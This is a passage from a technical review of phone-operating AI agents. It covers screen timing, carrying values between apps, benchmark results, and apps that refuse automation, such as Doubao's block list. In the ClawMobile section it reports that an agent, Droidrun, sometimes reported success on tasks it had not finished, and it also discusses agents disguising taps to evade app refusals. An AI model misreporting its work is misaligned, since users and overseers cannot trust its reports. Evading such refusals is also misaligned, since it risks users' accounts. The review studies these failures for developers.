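When the prompt stayed on screen for 650 milliseconds, the agent with a prepared plan succeeded in 33 of 42 trials and the ordinary agent in 21. Neither pressed a wrong key. At 500 milliseconds, the agent with a plan succeeded 28 times and the ordinary agent never did. At 700 milliseconds, they succeeded 40 and 37 times, a difference that could easily be chance.

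The benefit is therefore limited to prompts that last about as long as the agent takes to respond, or slightly less. The ordinary agent in this test typically responded in 0.57 seconds. Phone agents are many times slower, so a toast that lasts two or three seconds poses a similar problem for them.

The number of branches has to match the number of possible prompts. In a version with five possible keys, the agent pressed no wrong keys when it had room for five branches. When it had room for seven, it often filled the spare ones with catch-all conditions such as "unknown prompt" and a default key, and it pressed a wrong key in 15 of 42 trials. With room for only one or two branches, it wrote conditions so vague that they matched any prompt, and it pressed a wrong key in 13 and 12 trials respectively. On a phone, an unexpected prompt should make the agent stop and look instead of tapping "OK"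 by default.

Preparing actions gave no overall advantage when Dong and colleagues tried it outside their own test. On 39 tasks from DynaCU-Bench, the agent with prepared actions completed six and the ordinary agent completed seven. Four tasks succeeded only with prepared actions, all on dashboards where the agent could work out the response in advance. Five succeeded only without them, because they needed several steps, or a value or position that wasn't known beforehand.

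That last difficulty is serious on phones, where the agent often doesn't know where a button will be until the prompt appears. The method can choose a branch but can't supply new coordinates. Naming the button and finding it through the accessibility service might solve this, but Dong and colleagues didn't test it.

The method also depends heavily on the model. Only two of the six models tested clearly benefited, and they share the same basic architecture. The others took too long to pick a branch, wrote invalid plans or picked the wrong branch too often.

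The exit message avoids most of these problems because the response is always the same and the agent doesn't have to locate "back" on the screen. An agent could plan both presses in one step, pressing "back" once and then again if the message appears. An action that always presses "back" twice would be even faster, but it could go back more than one page in an app that doesn't show the message.

### Choosing how long to watch

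Some screens keep changing. In a feed of short videos, the agent has to decide which videos to watch and for how long. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Benchmarking Living-Screen-Native GUI Agents on Short-Video Platforms* with LivingScreen, a set of 499 tasks in a browser copy of a short-video app. The agent can take a screenshot, record a clip of any length or let the video run without watching. The tasks range from liking a particular video to comparing several clips or finding one that breaks the platform's rules.

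People completed 94.0% of the tasks while watching 9.7% of the total video time. The best model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, completed 69.3% while watching 11.9%. The totals are similar, but people looked briefly at 52% of the videos, watching no more than a tenth of each, and then chose which to watch for longer. None of the four best agents looked briefly at more than 26% of the videos in this way.

Yao and colleagues then examined 100 runs from each of these four agents. The agents watched too little of a video that mattered in 39% to 61% of their runs, depending on the agent. They spent too long on a video that was irrelevant or that they had already understood in 25% to 43%. Some runs had both problems.

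Changing the instructions didn't fix this. Seed-1.8, one of the agents, completed 65.6% of the tasks with its normal prompt, 56.3% when told to watch less, and 57.1% when told to watch more. When the prompt described how people do it, with a brief look first and a longer one only if the video seems relevant, it completed 59.4%. A developer probably has to train this skill or build the brief first look into the agent's software.

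Agents have similar difficulties on desktops. *Benchmarking and Improving GUI Agents in High-Dynamic Environments* (2026) introduces DynamicGUIBench, which covers four common kinds of changing desktop screen on which the agent can't see everything it needs at once. Current agents struggled on the benchmark. The paper's own method, DynamicUI, improved their results and remained competitive on another public benchmark.

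### Matching the method to the change

The right method depends on how long the change lasts and whether the agent has to respond to it or only read it.

| What happens on the screen | Suitable method | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| A page loads in an unpredictable time | A small model that judges when the screen is ready | It can accept a page whose content is incomplete |
| A lasting dialog or new page appears during reasoning | Interrupting the agent and starting again | The new screen must last longer than the agent's response |
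| A message appears briefly and needs no response | Saved frames and written notes | Extra images make some models less accurate |
| A brief prompt has a predictable response | An action prepared in advance | The agent must know the possible prompts and where to tap |
| A video or feed keeps playing | A brief look, then a longer one if needed | Current models choose badly, even with instructions |

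Most of this evidence comes from desktops and browsers. Even LivingScreen, which imitates a phone app, runs in a browser. The main phone evidence is Meituan's replayed recordings and Cao and colleagues' observation about leaving apps, and neither measures how much a phone agent's success rate would rise with better timing.

A developer can start with the screen recordings already in the agent's logs. They show how long each app's screen takes to stop changing and how long its messages stay visible. With that information, the developer can tell whether changing the length of the pause would be enough or whether the agent needs one of the more elaborate methods.

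## Carrying information and progress from one app to the next

After an agent switches apps, it has to rely on its own record of what it saw in the previous one. It also has to track its progress, because nothing on the phone shows, for example, that two of a task's four parts are finished.

### What a hand-off requires

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MemGUI-Bench*, gave agents 128 tasks, most of which depend heavily on memory. In one, the agent looks up the address and rent of the first flat listed in Mountain View in the app Apartments.com. It finds the address of Google's headquarters in Bing, then looks up the travel time between the two addresses in Citymapper. Finally, it writes the rent and travel time in a note in Joplin. The task takes about 19 steps and includes three hand-offs. At a hand-off, the agent has to get six things right:

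1. Finish in the first app. The agent may leave with the address but not the rent, because it won't need the rent until the last app.
2. Keep the exact value. A record such as "found the rent" or "about $3,000" is no use if the listing says $2,950.
3. Open the right app. The agent may open a different map app from the one the user named.
4. Confirm that the app is ready. Citymapper may still be loading, or it may reopen with an old route in the search fields.
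5. Use the value in the right place. The agent may swap the start and the destination, or send a correct message to the wrong person.
6. Remember what remains. Having found the travel time, the agent may report it to the user and stop without writing the note.

Current models still make several of these mistakes. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 300 long tasks on phones, desktops and the web. Agents lost values they had copied, forgot files they were supposed to produce, or stopped with a calendar event or follow-up message missing. In a simulated banking app, an agent submitted the same transfer twice. In a simulated travel app, an agent made five bookings, which looked like the right number, but duplicated one and omitted another. Shen and colleagues don't say how common each error was, and their examples mix desktops and phones.

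The test set-up also made remembering harder than it needed to be. The agents received only the current screenshot and their three most recent steps, so they could retain a value from ten steps earlier only by repeating it in their comments. Even so, Claude Opus 5.5 completed ten of the 12 tasks that pair a desktop with an Android phone, matching the human success rate of 83.3%. GPT-6-Astra completed seven and Gemini 4 Argon six.

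### How much success falls with several apps

Two benchmarks from 2024, AndroidArena and SPA-Bench, already had tasks of this kind. *MAPLE* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes AndroidArena's as fairly short and simple. Of SPA-Bench's 340 tasks, 40 were of this kind, half in English and half in Chinese. In one of them, the agent arranges a Zoom meeting, sends the invitation text to a contact on WhatsApp and sets an alarm for the meeting time.

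In a larger comparison, *MAS-Bench* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on an emulated phone with 92 tasks in a single app and 47 across several. The researchers measured each task's length as the fewest steps any of three experienced phone users took to complete it. Single-app tasks averaged 9.3 steps, and tasks across several apps averaged 17.7.

The table shows some of the results. T3A, M3A and MobileAgentV2 are agent frameworks that ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other rows are models working alone. The last column shows the success rate expected from the extra length alone.

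| Agent or model | One app (%) | Several apps (%) | Predicted from length (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| M3A | 56.5 | 38.3 | 34 |
| MAI-UI-8B | 56.5 | 34.0 | 34 |
| GLM-4.5V | 53.3 | 51.1 | 30 |
| T3A | 51.1 | 34.0 | 28 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 47.8 | 29.8 | 25 |
| MobileAgentV2 | 44.6 | 17.0 | 21 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 40.2 | 8.5 | 18 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 38.0 | 10.6 | 16 |

### Whether length alone explains the drop

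A longer task gives an agent more chances to go wrong, even if it never leaves the first app. If each step succeeds with probability p, an agent completes a task of n steps with probability

pⁿ

T3A completed 51.1% of one-app tasks. If each step has the same chance p of being correct, then p^9.27 = 0.511, so p ≈ 0.93, or about one error in 14 steps. At that error rate, T3A would complete about 28% of multi-app tasks, which take 17.66 steps. It completed 34.0%, so the extra steps alone can account for its drop, without any added difficulty from hand-offs. The same is true of M3A, MAI-UI-8B and Qwen3-VL-235B.

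GUI-Owl-7B completed four of the 47 tasks, when the formula predicts about eight based on length. Changing apps may therefore cause it extra trouble. But even if the prediction were exactly right, chance alone would produce a result this low about 7% of the time. MobileAgentV2 fell only two tasks short of its prediction.

The formula makes several assumptions that real tasks don't satisfy. It assumes that every step is equally risky, that errors are independent and that every mistake is final, although agents sometimes recover. It also assumes that the number of steps an agent takes grows in proportion to the number a person takes, and that all tasks in a group are about equally hard.

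This last assumption makes the predicted drop too large. Suppose an agent always succeeds at half of the tasks and never at the rest. If every task became twice as long but no harder in kind, its success rate would still be 50%, but the formula would predict 25%. Uneven difficulty could help explain why GLM-4.5V's success rate barely dropped. Because the predicted drop is too large, an agent that matches its prediction, such as MAI-UI-8B, could still be failing some tasks at hand-offs.

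Navigating each app may matter more than memory for some agents. When Zhao and colleagues gave MobileAgentV2 ready-made shortcuts to particular pages and functions, its success rate on tasks spanning several apps rose from 17.0% to 61.7%, close to the 64.1% it reached on single-app tasks with shortcuts.

### Some models barely drop

The commercial apps in *AndroidDaily* give a similarly mixed picture. Its percentages imply that 74 of the 350 tasks involve two or more apps.

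| Model | Up to one app (%) | Two or more apps (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **General-purpose** | | | |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.0 | 41.9 | 21.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.7 | 59.5 | 3.2 |
| Seed1.8 | 48.9 | 36.5 | 12.4 |
| Seed2.0 Pro | 46.0 | 43.2 | 2.8 |
| GLM-4.6V | 35.9 | 23.0 | 12.9 |
| **GUI-specialised** | | | |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 47.1 | 24.3 | 22.8 |
| Step-GUI-8B | 33.3 | 13.5 | 19.8 |
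| Step-GUI-30A3 | 33.0 | 17.6 | 15.4 |
| UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 26.8 | 8.2 | 18.6 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 25.5 | 7.4 | 18.1 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 22.3 | 6.8 | 15.5 |
| MAI-UI-8B | 12.0 | 1.4 | 10.6 |

Gemini 3 Flash and Seed2.0 Pro each lose about three points when a task involves several apps, which is too small a drop to support *AndroidDaily*'s conclusion that all models get sharply worse. With only 74 tasks, the true drop for either model could be anywhere from zero to ten points or more.

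The two Gemini models start at almost the same level, but only Pro falls steeply. *AndroidDaily* again attributes this to the 40-minute limit. If that is right, Pro may often have run out of time without losing any information, in which case a better memory wouldn't have helped.

The specialised models lose roughly half or more of their success rate on tasks that span several apps. *AndroidDaily* attributes their habit of repeating the same few actions to losing track of what they have done, which would hurt them most on tasks with several parts. But tasks that span several apps may also be longer or have more conditions, so moving between apps may not account for the whole loss.

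### What goes wrong when a task depends on memory

MemGUI-Bench tests memory more directly. Of its 128 tasks, 115 require the agent to remember specific information, and 78.1% involve passing information between apps. The tasks take from 3 to 160 steps, with an average of 36.2. In one of the longest, the agent opens ten listings for flats in Denver, then writes a note with the address, rent and number of bedrooms of each, sorted by rent.

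The table shows the share of tasks that four of the 11 agents completed on the first attempt. Agent-S2 is a framework that also saves lessons from earlier attempts.

| Agent | One app, 28 tasks (%) | Two apps, 56 tasks (%) | Three apps, 34 tasks (%) | Four apps, 10 tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3A | 46.4 | 28.6 | 29.4 | 30.0 |
| Agent-S2 | 50.0 | 19.6 | 26.5 | 10.0 |
| T3A | 42.9 | 16.1 | 23.5 | 0.0 |
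| GUI-Owl-7B | 21.4 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 0.0 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that passing information between apps is the main memory bottleneck, but most of the drop in success comes between one-app and two-app tasks, with no further drop at three apps. The number of apps also doesn't reliably show how much an agent has to remember. The ten-flat task needs only two apps, while the four-app tasks average about 30 steps, fewer than the benchmark average. M3A recalled and used a slightly larger share of the required information in four-app tasks (37.5%) than in one-app tasks (31.7%).

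According to MemGUI-Bench's *Failure Analysis*, running out of steps caused 72.3% of failures, ranging from 22.6% for Agent-S2 to 93.9% for AppAgent. These failures are labeled "timeouts", but the limit is on steps, not time.

In the other 343 failures, the most prominent problem was invented memory, which accounted for 58.9% on average. It took three forms:

- Partial: the agent remembers some values correctly and makes up or mixes up others.
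- Process: the agent is wrong about which steps it has completed, so it repeats or skips some.
- Output: the agent reads and stores the information correctly but then writes something else.

Together, these figures put invented memories at roughly a sixth of all failures. The true share could well be higher, because an agent that forgets what it has done may repeat itself until it runs out of steps, and the run would then be counted as a timeout. A developer who sees many runs reach the step limit should check the logs for repeated work before raising it.

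The success rates above are also approximate because a language model judged the runs. Liu and colleagues compared its verdicts with human ones and found that 17.5% of the runs it passed had failed, and that it rejected a fifth of the runs that had succeeded.

### How one wrong note spreads

If an agent misremembers a single value, every later step that uses it can go wrong. In another MemGUI-Bench task, the agent looks up the prices of a keyboard, a mouse and a mousepad in the shopping app Wish. It adds them up in the calculator app, takes off a 15% discount and adds 7% tax. Then it texts the three results to a phone number.

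Suppose the mouse costs $25, the mousepad costs $10 and the keyboard costs $45, but the agent notes the keyboard's price as $54.

| | Correct note | Wrong note |
|---|---|---|
| Keyboard | $45.00 | $54.00 |
| Subtotal | $80.00 | $89.00 |
| After the discount | $68.00 | $75.65 |
| With tax | $72.76 | $80.95 |

The agent does all the arithmetic correctly, but its message contains three wrong amounts. Nothing in the calculator or the messaging app reveals the mistake, because every number there matches the note. The agent or a reviewer has to go back to the screenshot from Wish to find it.

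The risk of an error grows with the number of values the agent must transfer. The Denver task requires 30, three for each of ten flats. If the agent transfers each value correctly 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all 30 right only 74% of the time. At 95% accuracy per value, that falls to 21%.

An agent can avoid retyping text, such as a meeting link, by copying it through the phone's clipboard. Some MemGUI-Bench tasks forbid this to test memory, which makes them harder in that respect than the same job would be for a user. Copying doesn't help if the agent selects the wrong text or if the value is part of an image.

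### Writing values down

The most direct remedy is to write each value down while it is still on the screen, together with where it came from and where it has to go. For the Mountain View task, such a record might look like this after the third app, with invented values for the flat and the journey:

| Item | Exact value | Source | Destination | Used? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat's address | 1200 Dale Avenue | Apartments.com, first result | Citymapper, start | Yes |
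| Google's address | 1600 Amphitheatre Parkway | Bing | Citymapper, end | Yes |
| Rent | $2,950 a month | Apartments.com, first result | Joplin note | No |
| Travel time | 34 minutes | Citymapper | Joplin note | No |

The last two rows also remind the agent that it hasn't finished. If the record includes the step number, a later check can find the right screenshot.

Liu and colleagues removed M3A's memory component and tested it on a sample of 40 tasks. Its completions fell from 13 to one, and it retained none of the information it needed. Agent-S2 fell from 11 to two when it lost both its memory of the current run and its lessons from earlier ones. These agents clearly need some record, but the test doesn't show how much written values contribute by themselves, because an agent without its memory probably also loses track of which actions it has taken.

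M3A normally starts each step with a fresh request to the model. When Liu and colleagues let it keep the whole conversation instead, its success rate across all 128 tasks rose from 32.8% to 51.6%. M3A ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which can take in up to a million tokens at once.

However, keeping the full history makes each step slower and more expensive. At the reading speed Dong and Jiang measured on a phone, 10,000 tokens of history would add almost seven seconds to a step unless the software could reuse earlier processing. Elaborate memory systems can use even more tokens and time. Agent-S2 used about 41,800 tokens and 27.5 seconds per step, compared with 13,000 tokens and 5.3 seconds for M3A. A short table of exact values is much faster and cheaper to process than a full history, but it can't help with a detail the agent didn't record.

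Agent-S2 saves lessons from earlier attempts, which may justify some of that cost when it can retry a task. Its success rate rose from 27.3% on the first attempt to 49.2% within three. But T3A, which saves no lessons, improved almost as much, from 22.7% to 42.2%, so much of the gain probably comes from having more attempts. The 40-task sample gives better evidence that the lessons help. Without them, Agent-S2 completed ten tasks within three attempts, down from 18.

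### Listing the subgoals and mapping each app

An agent can keep track of what remains by dividing the task into subgoals at the start, each tied to one app. MAPLE, an agent that Guo and colleagues later renamed Agent-SAMA, writes five different plans of this kind. A language model then chooses one by judging how well each fits the goal, how efficient it is and how likely it is to work.

As MAPLE carries out the plan, it builds a separate map, called a finite state machine, of each app it visits. Each screen is a state, which the model describes in words, and each action is a transition from one state to another. In a SPA-Bench task where the agent finds a video on YouTube, sets a timer in the Clock app and goes back to play the video, MAPLE can use its YouTube map to recognise the page it left.

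Guo and colleagues compared MAPLE with an earlier agent, Mobile-Agent-E, running both with GPT-4o on a physical Pixel 7 Pro. They used SPA-Bench's 20 English cross-app tasks and the 25 tasks in another benchmark, Mobile-Eval-E, 19 of which use several apps. The table shows how many tasks each version completed.

| Version | Mobile-Eval-E, 25 tasks | SPA-Bench, 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile-Agent-E | 18 | 15 |
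| MAPLE | 21 | 16 |
| MAPLE without any planning | 13 | 9 |
| MAPLE with a single plan | 17 | 12 |
| MAPLE without conditions for each screen | 18 | 14 |
| MAPLE without knowledge from earlier tasks | 17 | 14 |

Planning made the biggest difference: without it, MAPLE completed 22 of the 45 tasks instead of 37. No version removed only the map, so the map's own contribution is unknown. MAPLE's overall lead over Mobile-Agent-E is just four tasks, and the researchers graded the runs by hand.

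The lead may not carry over to other tests, because results for Mobile-Agent-E vary widely. It completed 72% and 75% of the tasks in Guo and colleagues' tests, but only 6.4% of the multi-app tasks in MAS-Bench and, on its first attempt, none of the 100 tasks in MemGUI-Bench. It averaged 6.2 steps on the multi-app tasks in MAS-Bench, which take a person 17.7. Zhao and colleagues attribute the low step count to errors that often ended its runs early. The set-ups differed, but the gap is so large that developers should test any remedy on their intended apps and tasks before relying on its published gain.

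### Checking on arrival

Like EcoAgent, MAPLE specifies in advance what each new screen should show. For each action, it lists what should be true afterwards and what must be true before the next step begins. For example, the expected result of opening Citymapper might be an empty search field. MAPLE then compares the actual screen with these conditions and records success, no change or failure.

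If the action didn't work, MAPLE uses the map to find the last screen it had confirmed as correct, goes back there and tries the subgoal again. After two failed attempts to recover, it makes a new plan for the task. In one run, it had to copy a shop's address from a map app but appeared to have tapped the wrong thing, so it planned to return to the search results and select the address again.

MAPLE completed five more of the 45 tasks with the conditions than without them. It also made fewer errors than Mobile-Agent-E and recovered from more of those it made. On the SPA-Bench tasks, MAPLE recovered from 42 of 63 errors, while Mobile-Agent-E recovered from 37 of 70.

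A check like this confirms that the agent is on the right screen, but not that it has carried over the right value. In the shopping example, the calculator opens normally and accepts either $54 or $45. A second check is worthwhile before any action that is hard to undo. The agent can compare what it has typed with its note, and the note with the original screenshot.

Going back also has limits when a task spans several apps, because retrying a subgoal may send a second message or transfer. An agent should check the destination app before repeating such an action, as the duplicate transfer in Shen and colleagues' tests shows. Checking each destination on the list at the end of a task would also reveal a missing calendar event or a duplicate booking.

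## Getting into third-party apps and back out

An agent may have the right information for the next app but be unable to use the app because it opens slowly, requires a password or blocks automated use. MAS-Bench, like AndroidWorld, largely avoids these obstacles because every app starts logged in with its permissions granted.

### What the agent sees and what it should do

| Obstacle | What the agent sees | Reasonable response |
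|---|---|---|
| Slow launch | The home screen, a logo or a blank page | Wait and look again, then reopen the app |
| Login | A request for a password or code, or a CAPTCHA | Give control to the user |
| Permission prompt | A system dialog, for example about contacts or location | Ask the user, unless they have already agreed |
| Payment redirect | A different app in front, showing an amount to pay | Accept the switch and let the user confirm the payment |
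| Screen closed to capture | A black screenshot or a nearly empty UI tree | Use a route the app permits, or give control to the user |
| App that refuses agents | An error, a forced logout or a ban in the agent's own rules | Stop, then use a route the app permits or give control to the user |

Waiting helps only with the first of these. An agent that waits at a login screen will run out of time without getting past it.

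A black screenshot usually means that the app has marked the window as secure, which Android allows for screens that show information such as bank balances. An empty UI tree is harder to interpret because the developer may have hidden sensitive content on purpose, or the app may not make its controls readable, as Zhang and colleagues found with Reddit and Instagram.

If an agent checks that the shopping app is still in front, a redirect to a payment app may lead it to press "back" and cancel the order. The agent needs to be told in advance that the switch is part of the task. After the payment step, the phone may return to the shopping app or stay in the payment app, so the agent should open the order page before deciding whether the payment failed.

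When the agent gives control to the user, it should say what it needs them to do, such as "log in to the cinema app", and stop capturing the screen while they type a password. When the user returns control, the agent needs a new screenshot before continuing, because the user may have done more than it asked.

### A slow launch mistaken for a failure

In *ClawMobile*, Du, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe a task in which the agent looks up the latest Premier League results in Chrome and writes a summary in Notes. They first gave it to Droidrun, one of the agents from the section on stale taps. In some runs, Chrome was slow to open, and Droidrun reported failure because the home screen was still in front and it concluded that Chrome hadn't opened. In others, it found the results and opened Notes but missed the control for creating a note, and sometimes reported success anyway.

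ClawMobile adds a coordinator, a language model that instructs Droidrun and can also send commands directly to the phone. Like MAPLE, it checks each action against an expected outcome, such as Chrome being in front, before moving on. If Chrome is still launching, it waits or tries again. If something else went wrong, it writes a new instruction or switches to another method. When a system command can perform the action, the coordinator tries that before using the screen, because the result is more predictable.

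Du and colleagues compared the two systems on a Pixel 9, using GPT-5.2 for both. The completion figures are human judgements of how much of each task the agent finished, so 73% doesn't mean that 73% of runs succeeded.

| Task | Droidrun, completed (%) | ClawMobile, completed (%) | Droidrun (s) | ClawMobile (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on the dark theme | 100 | 100 | 26 | 21 |
| Find the gold price in Chrome | 73 | 100 | 26 | 67 |
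| Install an app from Google Play | 33 | 100 | 29 | 117 |
| Play a music video on YouTube | 100 | 100 | 66 | 88 |
| Comment on a YouTube video | 85 | 100 | 121 | 235 |
| Copy football results from Chrome to Notes | 73 | 100 | 60 | 145 |

ClawMobile took 57.5 seconds longer than Droidrun on average, or roughly twice as long. Part of that gap probably comes from Droidrun stopping early, as it spent only 29 seconds on the installation task and finished a third of it. On the two tasks that both systems completed in full, ClawMobile was 8.5 seconds slower on average. The set-ups also differed, since ClawMobile ran on the phone and Droidrun ran on a connected computer.

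The coordinator still needed a capable screen agent. Without Droidrun, it reached the ten-minute limit on both YouTube tasks. Six tasks are too few to show how reliable ClawMobile is in general.

A developer can adopt ClawMobile's check of which app is in front without the rest of ClawMobile. The waiting limit should be long enough for slow phones, like the ones in Meituan's tests. Reopening an app is normally harmless, so the agent can retry a launch more freely than a payment.

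### How Chinese apps restricted Doubao

Waiting and retrying don't help if the developer of an app doesn't want agents using it. ByteDance's Doubao phone assistant ran into this within days of its release on the Nubia prototype in December 2025, when users reported that the messaging app WeChat had exited unexpectedly while the assistant was operating it.

WeChat denied taking any specific action and said the Doubao assistant may have triggered its existing security controls, according to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao*. Users of other apps, including the shopping app Taobao, reported failed logins, repeated CAPTCHAs and crashes, according to *第一款AI手机，被半个互联网“拒”了* (2026) from the Chinese technology site GeekPark. Doubao then stopped operating WeChat and limited what the assistant could do in financial apps, some games and apps that reward users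 for activity.

ByteDance released a consumer version of its Doubao Phone Assistant on 14 September 2026, with phone control still in beta, according to TechNode's *Doubao Phone Assistant launches consumer version with beta phone controls* (2026). ByteDance also introduced the Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP), which lets developers allow or refuse automation for a whole app, a page or a particular action.

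For the first 30 days, the Doubao assistant operated only system apps, apps from ZTE and ByteDance, and a few others whose developers had agreed, according to 界面新闻's *含DeepSeek、微信等，151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手*. From 14 October, it would gradually start operating any app whose developer hadn't refused, in stages that depend on the app's level of risk.

Many developers had refused by then. Doubao's list grew from 151 apps that morning to 155 later that day. Tencent, which owns WeChat, accounted for 66 of them, and Alibaba, which owns Taobao, for 23. The list also included the chatbots DeepSeek and Kimi, and apps from the delivery company Meituan, the video company Kuaishou, two large banks and the three main telecom operators.

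凤凰网科技's *豆包手机“拒绝清单”增至166款* (2026) reports that the list had grown to 166 by 22 October. It had 22 new apps, but Doubao had also merged the financial apps into a single entry, so the assistant avoids more than 166 apps. Doubao now blocks automation in banking, payment and credit apps itself, without waiting for their developers to refuse.

Some large apps, including the shopping app JD, weren't on the October lists. But the assistant may not yet be able to operate every app that hasn't refused. The list can also change quickly. The video service Mango TV was absent on 14 October but had joined by 22 October.

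Users can still open all these apps by hand. For example, someone who asks Doubao to send film times over WeChat has to write and send the message themselves.

An app may also react to the phone when the assistant isn't operating it. On 24 September, the game *Honor of Kings* began logging out users of the new Nubia phone. Doubao said the assistant had done nothing in the game, and GeekPark reports that testers saw the same problem with screen automation switched off. In mid-October, Yicai Global described the cause as unconfirmed.

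### Why apps refuse, and the case for letting agents in

Doubao's list doesn't give the developers' reasons, but 吕 (2026) suggests several in *151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手，微信、淘宝、王者荣耀、DeepSeek在列*, depending on the type of app. Messaging apps hold private conversations, which an agent could read or reply to by mistake. Shops have to deal with fraudulent orders and disputed payments. Banks need to know who is giving an instruction, and game companies need to keep out cheating software. Tencent's rules already ban unauthorised third-party software from its games.

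Simulated taps also resemble behaviour that security systems flag, so an app may block legitimate agents along with fraudulent ones. The industry hasn't settled who pays when an agent orders the wrong thing.

Commercial control is another likely reason. If a user asks Doubao to find the best-value phone, Doubao chooses what to show and Taobao just processes the order. 符 (2026) argues in *突发！豆包想操纵手机，被腾讯和阿里们集体“封杀”* that this threatens the position the big apps have held for more than a decade. According to GeekPark, platforms on the list that depend on visits to their own home pages were more likely to refuse than those that mainly want orders.

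Security concerns alone don't easily explain who refused. JD handles payments but wasn't on the list, while DeepSeek and Kimi, which people mostly use to chat, were. According to 符, Tencent began letting AI systems use WeChat's mini-programs, small apps that run inside WeChat, in June 2026. Each mini-program's developer can authorise this or write special functions for it. Tencent evidently accepts agents when it sets the terms, but this doesn't prove that its motive was commercial, because an official route is also easier to secure than simulated taps.

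Doubao defends its agent on the grounds of user choice. In statements from December 2025, summarised on DoNews' *豆包手机助手* page, it said that users authorise the sensitive permissions, can interrupt the simulated taps, and have a right to make reasonable use of AI, and that it doesn't store what is on the screen. On this view, people should be free to delegate any tap they could make themselves. Accessibility strengthens the argument, because people who struggle to see or press small controls have the most to gain from an agent, and blocking all agents shuts them out too.

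The disagreement is largely about whose permission counts. A user can let an agent read their messages but can't consent on behalf of the friends who wrote them. The user's consent also doesn't oblige a shop to cover the agent's mistakes. But a developer's veto also blocks harmless actions, such as looking up opening hours. SAEP allows narrower limits, so a developer could permit searches and refuse payments.

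An agent shouldn't disguise its taps to get around a refusal, whether or not the refusal is justified. The user could lose access to their account, which may matter far more to them than the task.

### Links and shortcuts into an app

The ready-made shortcuts that Zhao and colleagues gave to agents in MAS-Bench cover 11 apps. There were 88 of them, of three kinds:

- 70 deep links, which are addresses that open a particular page, such as Amazon's results for a product
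- 11 commands that trigger a function directly, such as opening the shopping cart
- 7 scripts that carry out a fixed series of actions, such as adding a product with certain options to the cart

The researchers found the links and commands in official documentation and the apps' own files. All 88 shortcuts kept working across at least five versions of each app, covering six months of updates. None could complete a whole task, so the agents also had to use the screen.

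The table shows results for all 139 tasks, including those in a single app.

| Agent or model | Success without shortcuts (%) | Success with shortcuts (%) | Steps without | Steps with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5V | 52.6 | 68.3 | 17.2 | 14.1 |
| MobileAgentV2 | 35.2 | 63.3 | 19.3 | 12.9 |
| MAI-UI-8B | 48.9 | 58.3 | 19.2 | 18.1 |
| T3A | 45.3 | 55.4 | 15.8 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 25.9 | 42.5 | 16.6 | 14.9 |
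| Qwen3-VL-4B | 22.8 | 23.7 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| ScaleCUA-32B | 23.1 | 21.6 | 19.2 | 18.9 |

The number of steps slightly exaggerates the saving, because a script counts as one step however many actions it performs. Time is a better measure. MobileAgentV2's average time per task fell by 30%, from 1,365 to 952 seconds, which is still nearly 16 minutes.

Shortcuts help only if the model uses them at the right times. ScaleCUA-32B almost never used them, so its small drop is probably due to chance. Qwen3-VL-4B used them often, but about a third of its shortcut calls were redundant, compared with 5% for GLM-4.5V.

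Zhao and colleagues also replaced the useful shortcuts with irrelevant ones in 23 tasks that span several apps. Qwen3-VL-4B's success rate fell by two-thirds and GLM-4.5V's by 7.7%. With so few tasks, that could mean as few as two more failed tasks for Qwen and one for GLM. Still, it makes sense to show the model only the shortcuts that suit the current task.

Shortcuts that agents made for themselves worked less well than those the researchers wrote. On half of the benchmark's tasks, T3A succeeded 43% of the time without shortcuts and 52% with the researchers' set. Its success rate fell to 34% when it used recordings of whole earlier tasks, because only a tenth of the replays worked. Shortcuts generated by another agent, Mobile-Agent-E, raised success to 49% but made the tasks slower.

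MAS-Bench's apps were already logged in, so its results don't show how often a link would lead to a login page instead. A link also doesn't give an agent permission to operate the page it opens, so an agent can't use one to get around a refusal.

### Functions that an app offers to agents

An app can go further and offer functions that an agent calls directly, such as "search courses" or "create a note". The agent sends the details as text and gets an answer back without finding a button.

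Android and iOS both provide interfaces for calling actions inside third-party apps. Android's AppFunctions, introduced with Android 16, lets an app declare functions that authorised agents can call. Apple's App Intents lets apps offer actions to Siri and the Shortcuts app. The app's developer decides what to offer on both systems, and Android also restricts which agents may call the functions. An independent developer building an agent therefore can't assume it will have access to a function just because the function exists.

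Ma (2026) reports in *Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus* that Doubao's consumer version combines simulated taps with supported tools for tasks that involve several steps or apps.

*OpenMobile-2* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents could gain if many apps offered such functions. The researchers built simulated versions of commercial apps and added more than 300 tools across over 50 apps. A tool and the corresponding taps change the same data, so the agent can search with a tool and then continue on the screen. About half of the 215 tasks involve more than one app, and an agent can complete every task without tools.

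The researchers trained two Qwen models on successful runs. One version of each learned only from runs with taps, and the other also learned from runs that mixed taps and tools.

| Model | Success with the screen only (%) | Success with tools available (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, before training | 9.3 | 12.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained on taps | 40.9 | 41.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained on taps and tools | 39.1 | 44.7 |
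| Qwen3.6-27B, before training | 46.5 | 50.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, trained on taps | 54.9 | 57.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, trained on taps and tools | 55.3 | 65.6 |

Just making tools available added one to four points. After training with tools, the gain rose to 5.6 points for the smaller model and 10.3 for the larger one, or about 12 and 22 more tasks. Their runs were also 4.8 and 5.8 steps shorter with tools. Training on taps alone didn't produce the same benefit, so the models evidently had to learn when to use a tool. Some other models did worse with tools. UI-Venus-1.5-8B, for instance, fell from 19.5% to 16.3%.

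The trained models also did better than those trained only on taps when Yan and colleagues gave them unfamiliar tools in MobileWorld. However, these results show what might be possible if developers cooperated, since the researchers wrote every tool in the simulation and no company could refuse to offer one.

### Checking a route that mixes tools and taps

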